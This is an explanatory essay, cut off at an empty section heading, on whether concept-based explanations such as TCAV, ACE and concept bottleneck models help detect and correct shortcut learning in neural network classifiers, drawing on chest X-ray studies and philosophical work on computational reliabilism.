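# Do concept-based explanations make neural network classifiers more reliable?

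## What is a concept-based explanation, and how could it make a classifier more reliable?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network responds to in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in an input. For a network that sorts animal photographs, the explanation might be that "striped" raises the score for "zebra". For one that sorts chest X-rays, it might be that a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture raises the score for "pneumonia", which doctors would want to know before using the network on patients. Researchers have proposed concepts as a way to make classifiers more reliable as well as easier to understand. Most of their experiments use images, but some use text, with small classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input.

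### Layers, activations and directions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the raw input (for an image, its pixel values), each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle layers should represent.

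A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A layer with 500 activations turns each image into a point in a 500-dimensional space, where images with something in common often lie towards the same side. If pictures of striped things lie further along one direction than other pictures do, that direction can stand for "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called such a direction a concept activation vector, or concept vector for short, and estimated it from example pictures, in one case using only 30 per concept.

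After finding a direction for stripes, Kim and colleagues still have to test whether stripes matter to the network's answer. They split the network at the chosen layer. Let f(x) be the activations at that layer for an image x, h the rest of the network, and v the concept vector. The network's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which the class score h(f(x) + εv) changes as ε moves away from zero. If a small step in the "striped" direction raises the score for "zebra", the network is sensitive to stripes on that image.

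### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. The problem is also called spurious correlation or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

One chest X-ray study recurs throughout the literature: *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from a third source, in Indiana, for testing only. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% at the other two sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random pneumonia image above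 a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by their hospital achieves a score of 0.861 on the same pooled test, because a pneumonia image most likely came from Mount Sinai and an image without pneumonia most likely came from NIH. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each training hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. So Indiana was no harder for the network than either of its own two hospitals, and the network lost only the extra score it had gained from differences between those hospitals, which had little to do with lungs.

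Zech and colleagues then deliberately strengthened the shortcut. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals (5%), the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

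Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue it used was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The token is now often used to illustrate the case, but it was found to influence the network that names hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. Even the hospital network could work without it, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. The AUCs strongly suggest that the pneumonia network also exploited differences between hospitals, but this is an inference. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they write that a pneumonia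 model "was found to base its predictions on hospital-specific markers".

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee came closer to a direct demonstration in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on data whose positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, as in several published systems. They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

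An ordinary test set hides all this because developers split one pool of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test images therefore have the same markers, come from the same hospitals and show the same rates of disease as the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all do well on test pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the objects, their network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned the position rule.

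*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) calls shortcuts "an essential open problem in medical image classification". In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four large X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. Their best network trained on a Spanish collection had an AUC of 0.944 on images from that collection, 0.646 on images from Stanford and 0.578 on images from a Boston hospital. A difference between the training data and the data a network is used on is called a distribution shift. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since the collections also differ in their patients and in how software assigned the labels.

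Testing at other hospitals would have caught the pneumonia case, but it can miss shortcuts that work across hospitals. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a typical shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Since drains are standard treatment, a network that detects them may score well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patient in the emergency room, as Zech and colleagues warned. DeGrave and colleagues also found that some cues, such as patients' sex and the way they stood, carried over from one data source to another. When a network does score worse at another hospital, researchers can't tell why from the score alone.

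### Heatmaps and concepts

The older way to look for a cause is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it affects the class score. Heatmaps can expose shortcuts. They led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect the left-right markers, which the swapping experiment then confirmed. But a heatmap only shows which parts of an image matter, so the viewer has to work out what the classifier is responding to there. The same COVID-19 heatmaps also highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues attributed this to differences in how patients stood and in the direction of the beam, a reasonable guess that they needed further experiments to support.

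Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. Mount Sinai's archive stored portable X-rays from the emergency department with inverted colours, so air appeared white. Pneumonia was less common among emergency patients than on the wards (32.8% against 41.1%), and a network could separate the two departments without error. If a network used the inversion to predict pneumonia, a heatmap would probably cover the whole image. "Inverted colours" is a concept that is easy to test for once someone has thought of it, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they went through images by hand.

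A concept-based explanation names the property a classifier uses, and it usually covers a whole class instead of one picture. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) ask that examples of a concept resemble one another and each mean something to a person on their own, and that the concept matter for predicting the class. In a widely used photograph classifier, they found that the police logo counted towards "police van" but the asphalt did not. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked contained a jersey.

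Kim and colleagues tested how well people read heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, then used pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people recruited online tried to judge the same thing from heatmaps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Concept scores for the same networks closely matched the results from the caption-free pictures. The comparison somewhat favors concept scores, because the 50 people never had to interpret one, and it covers only two heatmap methods.

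The explanations of Kim, Ghorbani and their colleagues are post hoc, meaning that researchers make them for a network that has already been trained and wasn't designed to be explained. This suits anyone who has an accurate network and does not want to retrain it, but the network may have no usable direction for the concept a doctor cares about. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Their model graded arthritis on knee X-rays from ten findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Such a model needs training images labeled with the concepts as well as the class, and labeling them takes experts' time.

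### From an explanation to fewer errors

Proponents expect concepts to help people find and correct a classifier's errors. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, write that concept-based explanations "enable detecting spurious correlations, inherent biases, or clever-hans", and review methods that use concepts to make models generalise better. Kim and colleagues suggest that concept scores may help experts fix a model's errors. Koh and colleagues report that accuracy improves when a person corrects the predicted concepts, and that a model guided to the right concepts can be more robust to distribution shift. DeGrave and colleagues, writing about explanation methods in general, call them a prerequisite for clinical use.

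However, an explanation does not change any predictions by itself. A network will keep making the same errors after someone has accurately described the shortcut it uses. Even in a concept bottleneck model, where the concepts are part of the computation, showing a doctor the concept values does not change the grade the model predicts. Someone has to act on the explanation, and that step can fail even when the explanation is correct.

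The simplest way to use a concept-based explanation is to keep a faulty classifier from being released. Before release, an auditor reviews the concepts that the network responds to, finds "hospital tag" among them, and rejects the classifier. This works only if the concept is on the auditor's list. With methods that test concepts one by one, somebody must already have suspected it, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that people may fail to pick the right concepts to test. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. Otherwise the audit may pass a bad classifier or reject a good one.

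Developers may prefer to repair the network by collecting better data, retraining with a penalty on the unwanted concept, or removing the concept's direction from the activations. Kim and colleagues' network for diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate, and the concept scores showed it giving weight to a type of aneurysm typical of the moderate grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but the researchers had no way to do this.

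Finding the part responsible may not be enough either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for individual components instead of concepts. In a general-purpose image network, they found one that concentrated on text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays. They switched off the corresponding component in a diagnostic classifier of the same design. The diagnosis changed for 5% of the images, and no more often for images with the corner-text pattern than for the rest. Switching off three suspect components changed the diagnosis for 10%, again with no difference between the two groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, but the experiment does not rule out the possibility that this classifier's diagnoses never depended much on the text.

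Concepts might also help with single errors while the classifier is in use. A radiologist who sees that the model has labelled an artefact as a bone spur can correct that value, and the model then recomputes the grade. This is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing wrong concept values with the right ones from the dataset. In a clinic, the radiologist has to notice the mistake, know the right value and have time to enter it, and the rest of the model has to respond sensibly to the new value. An unusual combination of concepts could also be a sign that a prediction needs a second look.

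Another possibility is to train a new classifier on concepts instead of pixels or raw activations. Using inputs such as "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space" is meant to keep the classifier from relying on the hospital's tag, but the network that predicts those concepts can itself learn them from a shortcut. Koh and colleagues note that a model that relies on spurious correlations can still predict concepts with high accuracy on a skewed set of validation images. The list of concepts may also leave out something the task requires, in which case the new classifier could rely less on shortcuts but be less accurate.

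Finally, an explanation may help the person making the decision, even if the classifier does not change. A doctor who sees "hospital tag" next to a diagnosis of pneumonia can disregard the diagnosis, and one who sees a plausible finding can rely on it. Decisions improve only if the explanation makes people trust the classifier more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and people do not always realize when they have misread an explanation. In the caption experiment, people who misread the heatmaps were about as likely to be very confident as those who read them correctly.

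## What would show that a classifier has become more reliable?

A classifier is reliable if its predictions are right on the cases people use it for. Claims about explainable AI often confuse reliability with how good the classifier's explanations are or how much people trust it, but any of the three can improve without the others. For example, a convincing but wrong explanation may raise a doctor's trust in a classifier without making it more accurate, and training the classifier on more varied X-rays may halve its errors without explaining any of its predictions.

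Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, also distinguish the computer's reliability from that of the person who forms beliefs from its output. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot is equally accurate in both cases, but the two people will not be right equally often. To measure how often people are right, researchers need to run an experiment with them rather than ask how much they trust the robot.

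### Accuracy on which cases?

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Accuracy under distribution shift is that share measured on data that differ from the training data, such as another hospital's X-rays. The choice of test data can matter more than anything else.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A tag appears on 490 of the pneumonia images and 10 of the others. Classifier A relies heavily on the tag. Classifier B uses the lungs instead, which are harder to classify from.

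| Group | Images | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, tag | 490 | 99% | 90% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| No pneumonia, tag | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| No pneumonia, no tag | 490 | 99% | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 97.4% | 90% |
| Mean of the four groups | | 59.5% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 20% | 90% |

A developer who judges by overall accuracy will choose A. That is the right choice for this hospital as long as nothing changes, since A makes about 26 errors and B makes 100. But A misses 8 of the 10 pneumonia patients without a tag, and another hospital may have many more such patients.

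A classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each group, weighted by the group's share of the images. Those shares change when the classifier moves to another hospital. If the tag is unrelated to the disease there and the four groups are equally large, A's accuracy is the mean of its group accuracies, 59.5%. If the tag mostly appears on healthy patients' images, A's accuracy can fall to nearly 20%. No mixture of these groups can push overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy. B becomes the better choice once the two small groups make up more than about 11% of the images.

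The floor holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same. A new scanner might lower accuracy in all four groups at once, and nobody could predict that from the table. Somebody also has to know about the tag to draw up the table.

The proportions in the example come from Delzer and Bender, who built training and validation sets of 1,000 images with groups of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. This left each small group with eight images for training and two for validation. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is almost useless for choosing between versions of a classifier. If a classifier gets two of ten images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 3% to 56%, compared with about 16% to 24% if it gets 80 of 400 right. Delzer and Bender used large test sets for most of their tasks, with at least 400 images per group on three of them. Their one naturally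 skewed medical dataset has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, only 117 of them in the smallest group. With a tenth set aside for testing, that group has about 12 test images, and each one changes the group's accuracy by about eight points.

Delzer and Bender use mean group accuracy as their main measure because, they say, it makes no assumption about which groups matter more, but weighting groups equally is also an assumption. A classifier with 99% accuracy on three groups and 20% on the fourth has a mean of 79%, which may look acceptable to people outside the fourth group. Some errors are also worse than others. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people should demand a higher success rate when more is at stake, and that false alarms and missed cases may need separate limits.

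### Confidence and referral

Most classifiers give a probability with each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration helps a doctor decide when to double-check a prediction, but like overall accuracy, it can hide poor performance on small groups. If classifier A reported 97.4% confidence on every image, it would be perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 images, even though it is right only one time in five on the small groups. Researchers therefore need to check calibration within each group, or on data from somewhere else.

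In selective prediction, a classifier refers some cases to a person and answers the rest, and it is usually judged by its accuracy on the cases it answers. If A refers the 20 images in the small groups to a radiologist, its accuracy on the other 980 is 99%, compared with about 97.4% if it refers 20 random images from the large groups. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may well do no better than the lower figure, because it treats the tag as strong evidence and is therefore confident when the tag misleads it. Any comparison has to hold the number of referrals fixed, since most classifiers can improve their accuracy by keeping only the easiest cases.

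### What makes an explanation good?

Researchers commonly judge explanations by four standards:

- Faithfulness: the explanation matches what the network computes.
- Stability: small, irrelevant changes to the input, or a second run of the method, leave the explanation much the same.
- Completeness: the concepts in the explanation account for most of the network's output, a property that some researchers measure with a formula.
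- Intelligibility: the people who need the explanation can understand it.

Making an explanation more faithful and complete can make it harder to understand. A printout of every weight in the network is faithful and complete, but nobody can understand it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) adopts a formulation by the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who treats explanation as minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the network. The right balance between the two depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network needs more detail than someone deciding whether to accept a single prediction.

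Intelligibility is fairly easy to test by asking people what they think the explanation means and how they expect the network to behave. Faithfulness is much harder to test. A radiologist can confirm that "cloudy patch in the lower lung" is a sensible reason to diagnose pneumonia, but can't confirm that the network relied on it.

A diagnosis can usually be checked against some ground truth, such as a laboratory result or the verdict of several doctors, but there is rarely an equivalent for explanations. We can inspect every weight in the network, but the weights aren't labelled with what they represent, so finding out whether the network uses the tag requires some method of interpretation. Whether such methods can be trusted is what we are trying to establish. Schuster and Boge add that benchmarks often don't help, because the developers of a method tend to define the property they have optimised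 for and then score rival methods on it.

Researchers can get closer to a ground truth by planting a shortcut in the data. Delzer and Bender, for instance, added a watermark to photographs of faces and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. They then knew what was in the data, but not how much of it a network would learn. They expected networks to exploit a complicated cue, such as a person's gender, less than a simple one. To find out how much a network learned, researchers still have to change the cue and see whether the predictions change, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the captions from their pictures.

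### Agreement between methods

When there is nothing to check an explanation against, researchers can at least compare explanations with one another. Schuster and Boge ask for this in two stages. Before anyone compares methods, each one should be consistent with itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Let z be an input together with the network's output, and X(z) the explanation. The condition for similar cases is

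if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where d′ is the distance between two cases, d is the distance between two explanations, and the researcher chooses the tolerances ε and δ to suit the context. A parallel condition requires distant explanations for distant cases, with some room for exceptions. Since z includes the output, the rule doesn't demand a steady explanation when a tiny change to an image flips the network's answer. A method that gave the same explanation before and after the flip would conceal a weakness in the network.

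Methods that pass can then be compared. Those with the same goal should agree about the same case, though they need not agree about everything. Schuster and Boge take the idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who described truth as "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses all point to the hospital tag, that result is probably not an artefact of any one of them.

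It is important here that explanations differ when the cases differ. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which most of the heatmap methods tested gave strikingly similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such heatmaps can't be showing what the network learned, even if they are stable and agree with one another.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each method names the wrong concept for 20% of networks. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong for 4% of networks, and they name the same wrong concept even less often. If their mistakes have a common cause, both can name the same wrong concept for 20% of networks. Concept methods have many possible common causes of error. Two methods may use the same example photographs of striped things, and if most of these show animals on grass, both may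 find a direction for grass instead of stripes. Both may also assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the same layer. Checking that each method gives consistent results doesn't solve this, because a skewed set of photographs can produce the same mistake every time.

It is also unclear what should count as similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing whole networks by measuring how far apart their output probabilities are. But a network that relies on the tag and one that relies on the lungs may give much the same outputs on ordinary test images. The rule would require similar explanations for both, even though an auditor needs to know how they differ. Test images with the tags moved would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspected that a network relied on the tag would think to make them. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that some comparisons will need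 measures that take a network's architecture into account.

Schuster and Boge also accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and they leave the question of how often consistent explanations are correct to later experiments. For now, failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one, because if two methods give different answers to the same question about the same network, at least one of them is wrong. They cite studies in which LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, often gave different answers.

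### Trust without transparency

Some philosophers doubt that people need to see inside a computer system to trust it. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) begin with computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow and check. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people may justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

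Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. One is a history of successes and failures. Another is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. The third is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own, and the fourth is robustness analysis, which means checking whether different models give the same result. Their example of robustness analysis compares two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill, which its developers traced to a simplified assumption about who meets whom. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for relying on each of these sources, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

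Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to neural networks and states that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing justifies inferring criminality from a face. He thinks reliability also requires a basis in scientific knowledge and scrutiny by a research community.

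Durán also uses the case to argue against transparency, on the grounds that the functions that produced an answer can't justify it. This seems right, but an explanation can be useful without justifying anything. An explanation showing that the network relied on some irrelevant difference between the two sets of photographs would be a good reason to reject the network. Durán mentions a similar reply in a footnote.

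In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) objects to relying on past performance alone. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. In some fields, rare cases are also so varied that even a large test set misses most of them. Researchers know which principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold, but they don't know this for a neural network, so they can't say in advance where it will fail. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such networks on other grounds.

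The pneumonia network that lost its advantage in Indiana fits Duede's description well. His objection has less force against Durán and Formanek's full list, which includes much more than test scores. But validating neural networks consists mostly of testing them on data, and the results cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to include. Schmidt and Blatt, who want to improve computational reliabilism rather than replace it, conclude that it can't bypass transparency altogether. Most users will have to rely on independent certifiers, who need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt draw here on *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), where Alvarado argues that nobody can tell what kinds of errors to look for without some knowledge of how a system works.

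### Explanations as hypotheses

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses computational reliabilism to defend post hoc explanations. If people can rely on a network without fully understanding it, they can also rely on an imperfect method of explaining it, provided they test what it suggests. Oh concedes that these explanations are approximations. Complexity theorists have shown that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and fully faithful is computationally intractable. Oh therefore asks researchers to state the limits of an explanation and treat it as a source of hypotheses.

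Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. The best network's explanations highlighted nerve structures and two lesser-known cell types instead of the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. They also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in diabetic patients, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

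This is good evidence that explanations can lead to discoveries, but the measurements confirmed a claim about the pancreas, not about the network. An explanation could misdescribe a network and still inspire a true hypothesis about a disease. Someone auditing a classifier needs an explanation that is true of the network, even if it reveals nothing about the disease. For example, "hospital tag" is a valuable explanation because the network does rely on the tag, which is irrelevant to pneumonia.

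The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that post hoc explanations only approximate the network, and she prefers models that people can understand directly. Oh replies that those models, too, only approximate the world. The comparison is not quite fair, because when an interpretable model is wrong about the world, it makes wrong predictions that researchers can count. A wrong explanation doesn't change the network's predictions, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone designs an experiment to find it.

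Such experiments are often possible, however, and Oh's approach then offers more than agreement between methods or a record of past success. If a network relies on the tag, moving the tag should change its diagnoses, as swapping the left-right markers did in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment. A researcher can run this test without knowing the complete truth about the network, but the result confirms only one claim, and the network may have other shortcuts. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies mainly on one case study and gives no measurable standard for how close an approximation has to be.

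### A fair comparison

When someone uses an explanation to reduce a classifier's errors, they should compare the result with what they could have achieved without it. Suppose a team labels 1,000 X-rays by whether they show a tag, uses the labels to find a concept vector, and removes that direction from the network's activations. Worst-group accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. The team could instead have used the same labels to retrain the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. This method, called deep feature reweighting, involves no explanation. If it would have raised worst-group accuracy to 70%, the concept vector provided no benefit over using the labels directly.

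Delzer and Bender point out that papers introducing a new method usually compare it with only a few others, on datasets and measures that vary from paper to paper. Their study therefore starts every repair method from the same faulty networks. Its baselines include deep feature reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors. Independent benchmarks have sometimes found that ordinary training does as well as methods designed to correct shortcuts.

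Equalising effort is harder when methods need different kinds of help. One method in Delzer and Bender's comparison works without group labels, but a teacher has to judge many altered images. In practice the teacher would be an expert. In a large experiment it can be a second network that doesn't have the bias. Such a network takes almost no effort to use, but a hospital with the same problem would not have one.

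The right baseline also depends on what the concepts are for. A concept bottleneck model should be compared with an ordinary network trained on the same images, preferably one that also learns from the concept labels. If a doctor spends two minutes correcting concept values, the baseline is a doctor who spends those two minutes on the diagnosis itself. If the concepts are meant to help doctors decide, the baseline is doctors who see the same predictions without the concepts. In each case, concepts have improved reliability if the classifier, or the person using it, makes fewer errors on data relevant to the intended use than a baseline with the same labels and effort.

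## How are concepts extracted from a trained classifier?

To extract concepts, a researcher picks a layer of a trained classifier and looks for patterns in its activations that a person can name. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) distinguishes two approaches. In concept detection, a researcher specifies a concept such as "striped" and checks whether the activations carry information about it. In concept discovery, an algorithm splits the activations into recurring patterns without concept labels, and people work out afterwards what the patterns mean. The best-known early methods were for detection, but researchers have since largely moved to discovery because nobody can list in advance everything a network might respond to.

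### Matching units to labelled regions

A layer of an image network often has a few hundred units, each producing a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in the picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether single units respond to single nameable concepts. The researchers merged several collections of photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and textures. The merged collection, Broden, covers more than a thousand concepts, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

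They ran every picture through the network and marked the places where a unit's activation was in its own top 0.5%. They then compared the marked region M with the region L that people had labelled with a given concept:

overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The overlap is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their overlap is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with the highest overlap.

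This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared, so the choice matters less for comparing networks than for finding out what one unit does. They also took a network that recognises places and asked people online whether the labels fitted the highlighted patches, counting only units that people could interpret. At the last of the five layers tested, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

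Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts line up with single units in particular. Rotating the space of activations loses no information, and a network adjusted for the rotation gives the same answers. But when they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last of these layers, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to line concepts up with single units, but not always, and Network Dissection misses concepts that are spread over several units.

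The method needs pixel-level labels for every concept and takes all its names from them. If a unit responds to something that isn't in Broden, it gets a low score or a wrong name. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the problem in the philosophy of science that the best hypothesis on a limited list may still be false. He adds that one region of a picture fits many descriptions, so where people see an aeroplane, the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

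### Testing a concept with example pictures

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), needs no outlines and can find concepts that are spread over many units. The analyst supplies pictures of the concept, random pictures, and images of the class in question. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, with weights w and a constant β, to make w·a + β positive for the activations a of the concept pictures and negative for those of the random ones. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary (its "normal"), and scaling it to length 1 gives the concept vector v.

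The accuracy of this linear classifier shows whether the layer carries information about stripes. Kim and colleagues found that they could read colours from every layer of a network, but objects and people more accurately from the later ones. A network can carry information about a hospital tag without using it in the diagnosis, however, so a second step measures how sensitive the class score is to the concept. In terms of the gradient ∇h(f(x)), which lists how fast the class score rises with each activation of image x, the sensitivity is

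S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra images:

| Zebra image | Gradient | Sensitivity to "striped" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

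For image 5, the sum is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.6 if the sensitivity of image 3 were −20.

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any set of pictures, even a random one. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Because they test two hypotheses, they use a stricter cut-off (a Bonferroni correction). In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly excluded it.

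Passing the test shows that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also doesn't reveal flaws in the concept pictures, such as grass behind most of the striped objects, because every run uses the same ones. Sorting other pictures by how well they match the vector is a useful check. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were all pinstripes.

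In widely used photograph classifiers, TCAV gave high scores to "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. The user names the concepts, so the results are easy to read, but TCAV can only find concepts that somebody thinks to test. Räz points out that it is also limited to information that a linear classifier can read, and that a set of examples never fully determines which concept they illustrate.

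### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to find concepts without anyone proposing them. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), takes a classifier and some images of one class, 50 in their experiments. It cuts each image into patches of similar pixels at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. That makes about 7,000 patches per class. ACE enlarges each patch to the size of a full image, runs it through the network, and groups the resulting activations by k-means clustering, which minimises

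Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − c(i)‖²

where aᵢ is the activation vector of patch i and c(i) is the centre of its cluster. ACE then drops the patches that fit their cluster badly and gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score, with the cluster's patches as the concept pictures.

The output is a ranked list of unnamed clusters of image patches. In a test, 30 people correctly picked out a patch from another concept 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Naming the clusters was harder, and when participants described one in a single word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". An auditor would have to find out which of these the network responds to, because a classifier that relies on faces will fail in different cases from one that relies on people.

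The clusters mattered to the network's predictions. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted patches of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so it could usually recognize those classes from their parts without the normal arrangement.

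ACE can miss a concept that appears in only a few of the 50 images, because it discards clusters that are too small. It also can't detect a property that depends on how parts are arranged. And because it assigns each patch to exactly one cluster, a patch that is both striped and furry is grouped as only one of the two.

### Splitting activations into parts

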